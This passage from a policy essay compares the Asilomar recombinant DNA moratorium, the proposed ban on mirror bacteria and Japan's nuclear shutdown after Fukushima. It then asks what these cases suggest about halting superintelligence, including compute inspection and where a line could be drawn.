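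The scientists had overestimated the danger. NIH loosened its rules in stages from the late 1970s, after researchers had done many of these experiments without causing the harm they had feared. Their mistake delayed two types of experiment by about seven months and then kept containment unnecessarily strict for a few years. The field still advanced, and by 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

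Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can defer a narrow set of experiments and then resume them, but much weaker evidence that they could hold back something dangerous for decades. The moratorium was short, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. The rules could also be relaxed safely because researchers could learn from small, contained experiments. If the first experiment could have caused a catastrophe, they could not have safely used it to learn that the rules were too strict.

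The historian Luis Campos thinks people remember the meeting too fondly. He told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that it was "incredibly messy and human" and that the participants didn't start setting guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. Technical questions dominated, and nobody gave talks about the people the technology would affect.

The scientists were also judging their own work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who signed the 1974 letter, had helped to invent the technique. If anything, they were too strict, though one would expect inventors to be too lenient. The discussion was also narrow, which is a more lasting problem. Experts on containment can judge whether a bacterium is likely to escape, but they have no special authority to decide what the public should accept.

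### Why biologists turned against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

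In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. The group included no immunologists or specialists in infectious disease. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, told Ornes that everybody there thought mirror bacteria were "cool". They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make new drugs.

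Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was studying the danger of mirror cells with money from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none did. A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

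In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria or any other mirror organism. Kate Adamala, the first author, had shared a grant to work towards mirror cells. Glass also signed the paper.

The danger seemed credible for two main reasons. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria or fight them off. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have much the same difficulty. Mirror bacteria probably wouldn't starve either, because some common nutrients have no mirror form and would feed them as well as they feed ordinary bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

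The inquiry persuaded several people who had good reason to resist its arguments, and most of the authors had started out sceptical. Glass said the arguments made him feel ill, because his work of the past 20 years might have helped to prepare a disaster. This weakens the objection that the inquiry was likely to find a catastrophe because its funder was interested in them.

They gave no probability of catastrophe, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build mirror life, since their recommendation holds "unless compelling evidence emerges" that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This sounds like Felix, but they had a specific mechanism for the harm and had searched hard for reasons to dismiss it.

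Ordinary caution can support the same ban because little would be lost. Chemists can already make mirror molecules for drugs without mirror bacteria, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few other benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity. If the chance that mirror bacteria would kill a tenth of humanity were only 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would still be 80,000 deaths. A cheaper way to make certain drugs would hardly justify that risk.

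Containment, the solution at Asilomar, would not be enough here. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues think others could remove this safeguard fairly easily once the bacteria existed, or use the same method to make bacteria without it. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

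### The argument about ribosomes

Adamala and colleagues would forbid research that aims to create mirror bacteria. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins a cell needs, and would consider monitoring sales of some ingredients. They want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and other research, and they think most work on synthetic cells should continue.

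Some scientists would draw the line earlier, at mirror ribosomes, which are mirror-image versions of the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Adamala thinks going from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, replies that mirror ribosomes might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can, and that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

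Both could be right about the ribosome itself, which couldn't reproduce on its own and could well be useful. They disagree about how difficult the later steps would be. If those steps would take another 30 years, banning mirror ribosomes would mean giving up some medicines for very little safety, but if they would take two years, the ribosome may be the last convenient place to stop.

Other critics doubt the danger. Some point out that certain sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even in germs, and that the immune system recognises both. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382 on my list" of things that could harm the human race. He also thinks the risk is very difficult to assess because so much is unknown, which makes such a low ranking hard to justify.

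Researchers could safely answer some of these objections by experimenting with separate mirror molecules, and Adamala and colleagues suggest such research. But these experiments could not show how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a forest, which researchers could learn directly only by releasing one.

In a commentary accompanying the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, the organisers of a workshop on the subject recommend "evidence gates" as an option between a ban and open research. Each gate is a scientific milestone, chosen beforehand, that would trigger a fresh assessment. Low-risk work could proceed, while self-replicating systems would face restrictions. The gates would avoid a premature ban on ribosomes, but they would be useful only if reviewers could judge the next step before anyone took it.

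### What had funders and governments done by late 2026?

UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation won't fund research that leads to a mirror microorganism, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports similar decisions by several other American funders. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that British experts who met that January wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can replicate itself. An October 2026 scan for the European Commission's ethics advisers, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, described development as a continuum and called on policymakers to discuss stopping points now.

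The United States has taken the strongest action so far. A policy issued in summer 2026 bars federal funding for research that makes germs more dangerous, and a footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's effective date. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences grants for five years.

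The policy doesn't stop private companies, because that would require a new law. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the American rules. An international group that includes several Chinese scientists is still preparing recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

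The American rules also show how a narrow ban can become part of a much wider one. They cover all germs and continue the 2025 suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. A scientist could support the ban on mirror organisms and still think the policy as a whole does more harm than good.

According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, no research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The warning probably contributed to this restraint, but the technology was also easy to give up. *Biological risk from the mirror world* calls it a minor subfield that never attracted much money. Restraint will be harder if better chemistry and synthetic cells make a mirror bacterium cheap to build.

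### What Japan's nuclear shutdown cost

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The country's other reactors stopped over the next 14 months. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. They found that power companies burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. HumanProgress' *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle* gives the study's estimate as 1,280 deaths over four years.

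The method assumes that whatever caused the price rise did not affect death rates in any other way. This is plausible, since an accident triggered the shutdown. But the Japanese government also urged people to save electricity, so some may have left their heating off out of duty rather than to save money. The shutdown would still have contributed to any resulting deaths, but lower prices might not have prevented them.

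Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. They attribute an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cite a projection of 130 from radiation, for a total of 1,362. This is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths they attribute to the shutdown in the places they studied, so their conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country. They add that electricity prices stayed high after the study period, which would have increased the number of deaths from the shutdown.

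The evacuation, which was also a precaution, caused about 90% of the deaths attributed to the accident in this comparison. Some of the evacuation presumably prevented harm from radiation, so not all of those deaths were needless. But a smaller evacuation might have caused fewer deaths, so counting all of them against nuclear power may overstate its harm.

Whether the shutdown was a mistake depends on how many deaths it prevented in future accidents. The comparison doesn't settle this, because closing the other reactors couldn't undo the accident. Japan had had one accident of this kind in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power. If accidents continued at that rate and each killed 1,362 people, running the reactors would kill an average of 1,362 ÷ 45, or about 30 people a year. The shutdown killed 1,280 ÷ 4 = 320 a year, more than ten times as many.

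The two would be equal only if the average accident killed about 14,400 people (320 × 45) or accidents happened much more often than in the past. Either is possible, since one accident is very little evidence and the next could happen closer to Tokyo. The calculation also leaves out deaths from breathing the extra smoke, which would make the shutdown look worse.

Ordinary caution could have justified closing the other reactors temporarily, because nobody knew after the accident whether they had similar weaknesses, and engineers needed time to inspect them. Japan began restarting reactors under stricter rules in 2015. Nora would have reopened each reactor as soon as it passed inspection, whereas Felix would have waited for proof that none could ever fail. The study is better evidence against a long shutdown than against the precautionary principle in general. The title of the published version,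 *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), reflects this better.

Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. The main worry about the closures is air pollution, and any estimate of the deaths depends on what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Replacing nuclear power with coal makes the air dirtier, and replacing it with wind and solar power may have a similar effect if the same turbines and panels could have replaced coal instead. A researcher who assumes that Germany would have built fewer turbines and panels if it had kept its reactors will find a smaller death toll. Supporters can also point to the accidents and radioactive waste that the closures avoid, which are much harder to measure than deaths from coal smoke.

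### What makes a branch easy to hold back

The three cases differ in ways that affect whether people can restrict one technology and what they lose by doing so.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror bacteria | Nuclear power | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people undo a failure? | Nobody knew | Probably not | Partly | Probably not |
| Who could build it? | Many laboratories | Nobody yet | Governments and large companies | Perhaps a few companies |
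| Commercial value | Small at first | Small | Large | Potentially enormous |
| Could inspectors detect it? | Rarely | Partly, through sales of ingredients | Easily | Large training runs, but not new ideas |
| Is there a clear line? | Fairly clear | Clear for organisms, disputed for ribosomes | Clear | Not yet |

Restraint can work even when not every condition favors it. Many laboratories could have secretly broken the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, yet it held because leading scientists supported it and nobody had to wait long. Nuclear power plants are easy to find and switch off, but by 2011 a whole country depended on them. Mirror bacteria are the most promising case for a lasting ban, because people can stop before any business or infrastructure depends on them.

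A halt to superintelligence would be less disruptive than Japan's shutdown because it would leave existing AI systems running, so nobody would lose a service they already relied on. People would instead miss out on future benefits, as they did with the ban on strep A vaccine trials, but those losses could be just as large.

The strongest reason to include superintelligence among the technologies worth stopping is that people can lift a ban but couldn't recover from extinction. A lasting halt is much less likely when a technology is commercially valuable. Adamala and Glass gave up a project that few companies wanted. The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter also worry about what they are building, but their employers expect to earn fortunes from more capable systems and fear that rivals will build them first.

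Few capable developers exist for now because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors could find most of those chips, since a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a power station. This advantage won't last if training keeps becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Inspectors would then have to look for runs a thousandth of the size, and they couldn't inspect researchers' ideas for shrinking them further.

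### Can anyone separate superintelligence from useful AI?

The line around mirror bacteria works well because it separates the useful products from most of the danger. A mirror molecule can be a good drug, and although it can do harm, as any drug can, it can't reproduce. With AI, the same ability may be both useful and dangerous. A system that could run an entire research programme to cure cancer could probably run one to build a more powerful AI.

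Scientists are also very unlikely to create a mirror bacterium by accident. An ordinary bacterium can't evolve into one, because evolution would have to reverse all its molecules. Somebody would have to build it deliberately, so a rule against research with that goal covers most of the danger. A similar rule for AI would miss a company that wanted only a better programming assistant and trained something far more capable than it expected.

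Governments could instead restrict an ingredient that the dangerous technology needs. Hardly anyone needs a complete mirror genome except to make a mirror organism, so restricting those genomes would block little else. But useful AI systems need computation as well as dangerous ones, so any limit on computation low enough to be safe will prevent some useful systems from being built.

Separating specialised systems from general ones would be easier. AlphaFold can't plan a cyberattack, however good its predictions about proteins become, so regulators could exempt systems like it from almost any limit. The hard cases are the general assistants that people use to write, program and do research. A ban that leaves those free to improve will miss much of what worries Nora, while one that restricts them will cover much of what people now mean by AI.

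Governments could also draw the line at using AI to develop better AI, which resembles the mirror ribosome because it could make all the later steps much easier. This would leave doctors and lawyers free to use the same models, but inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which often looks much the same. Governments would also have to make AI companies stop something they already do every day, which is use their models to help build the next ones, whereas biologists are still arguing about whether to build the first complete mirror ribosome.
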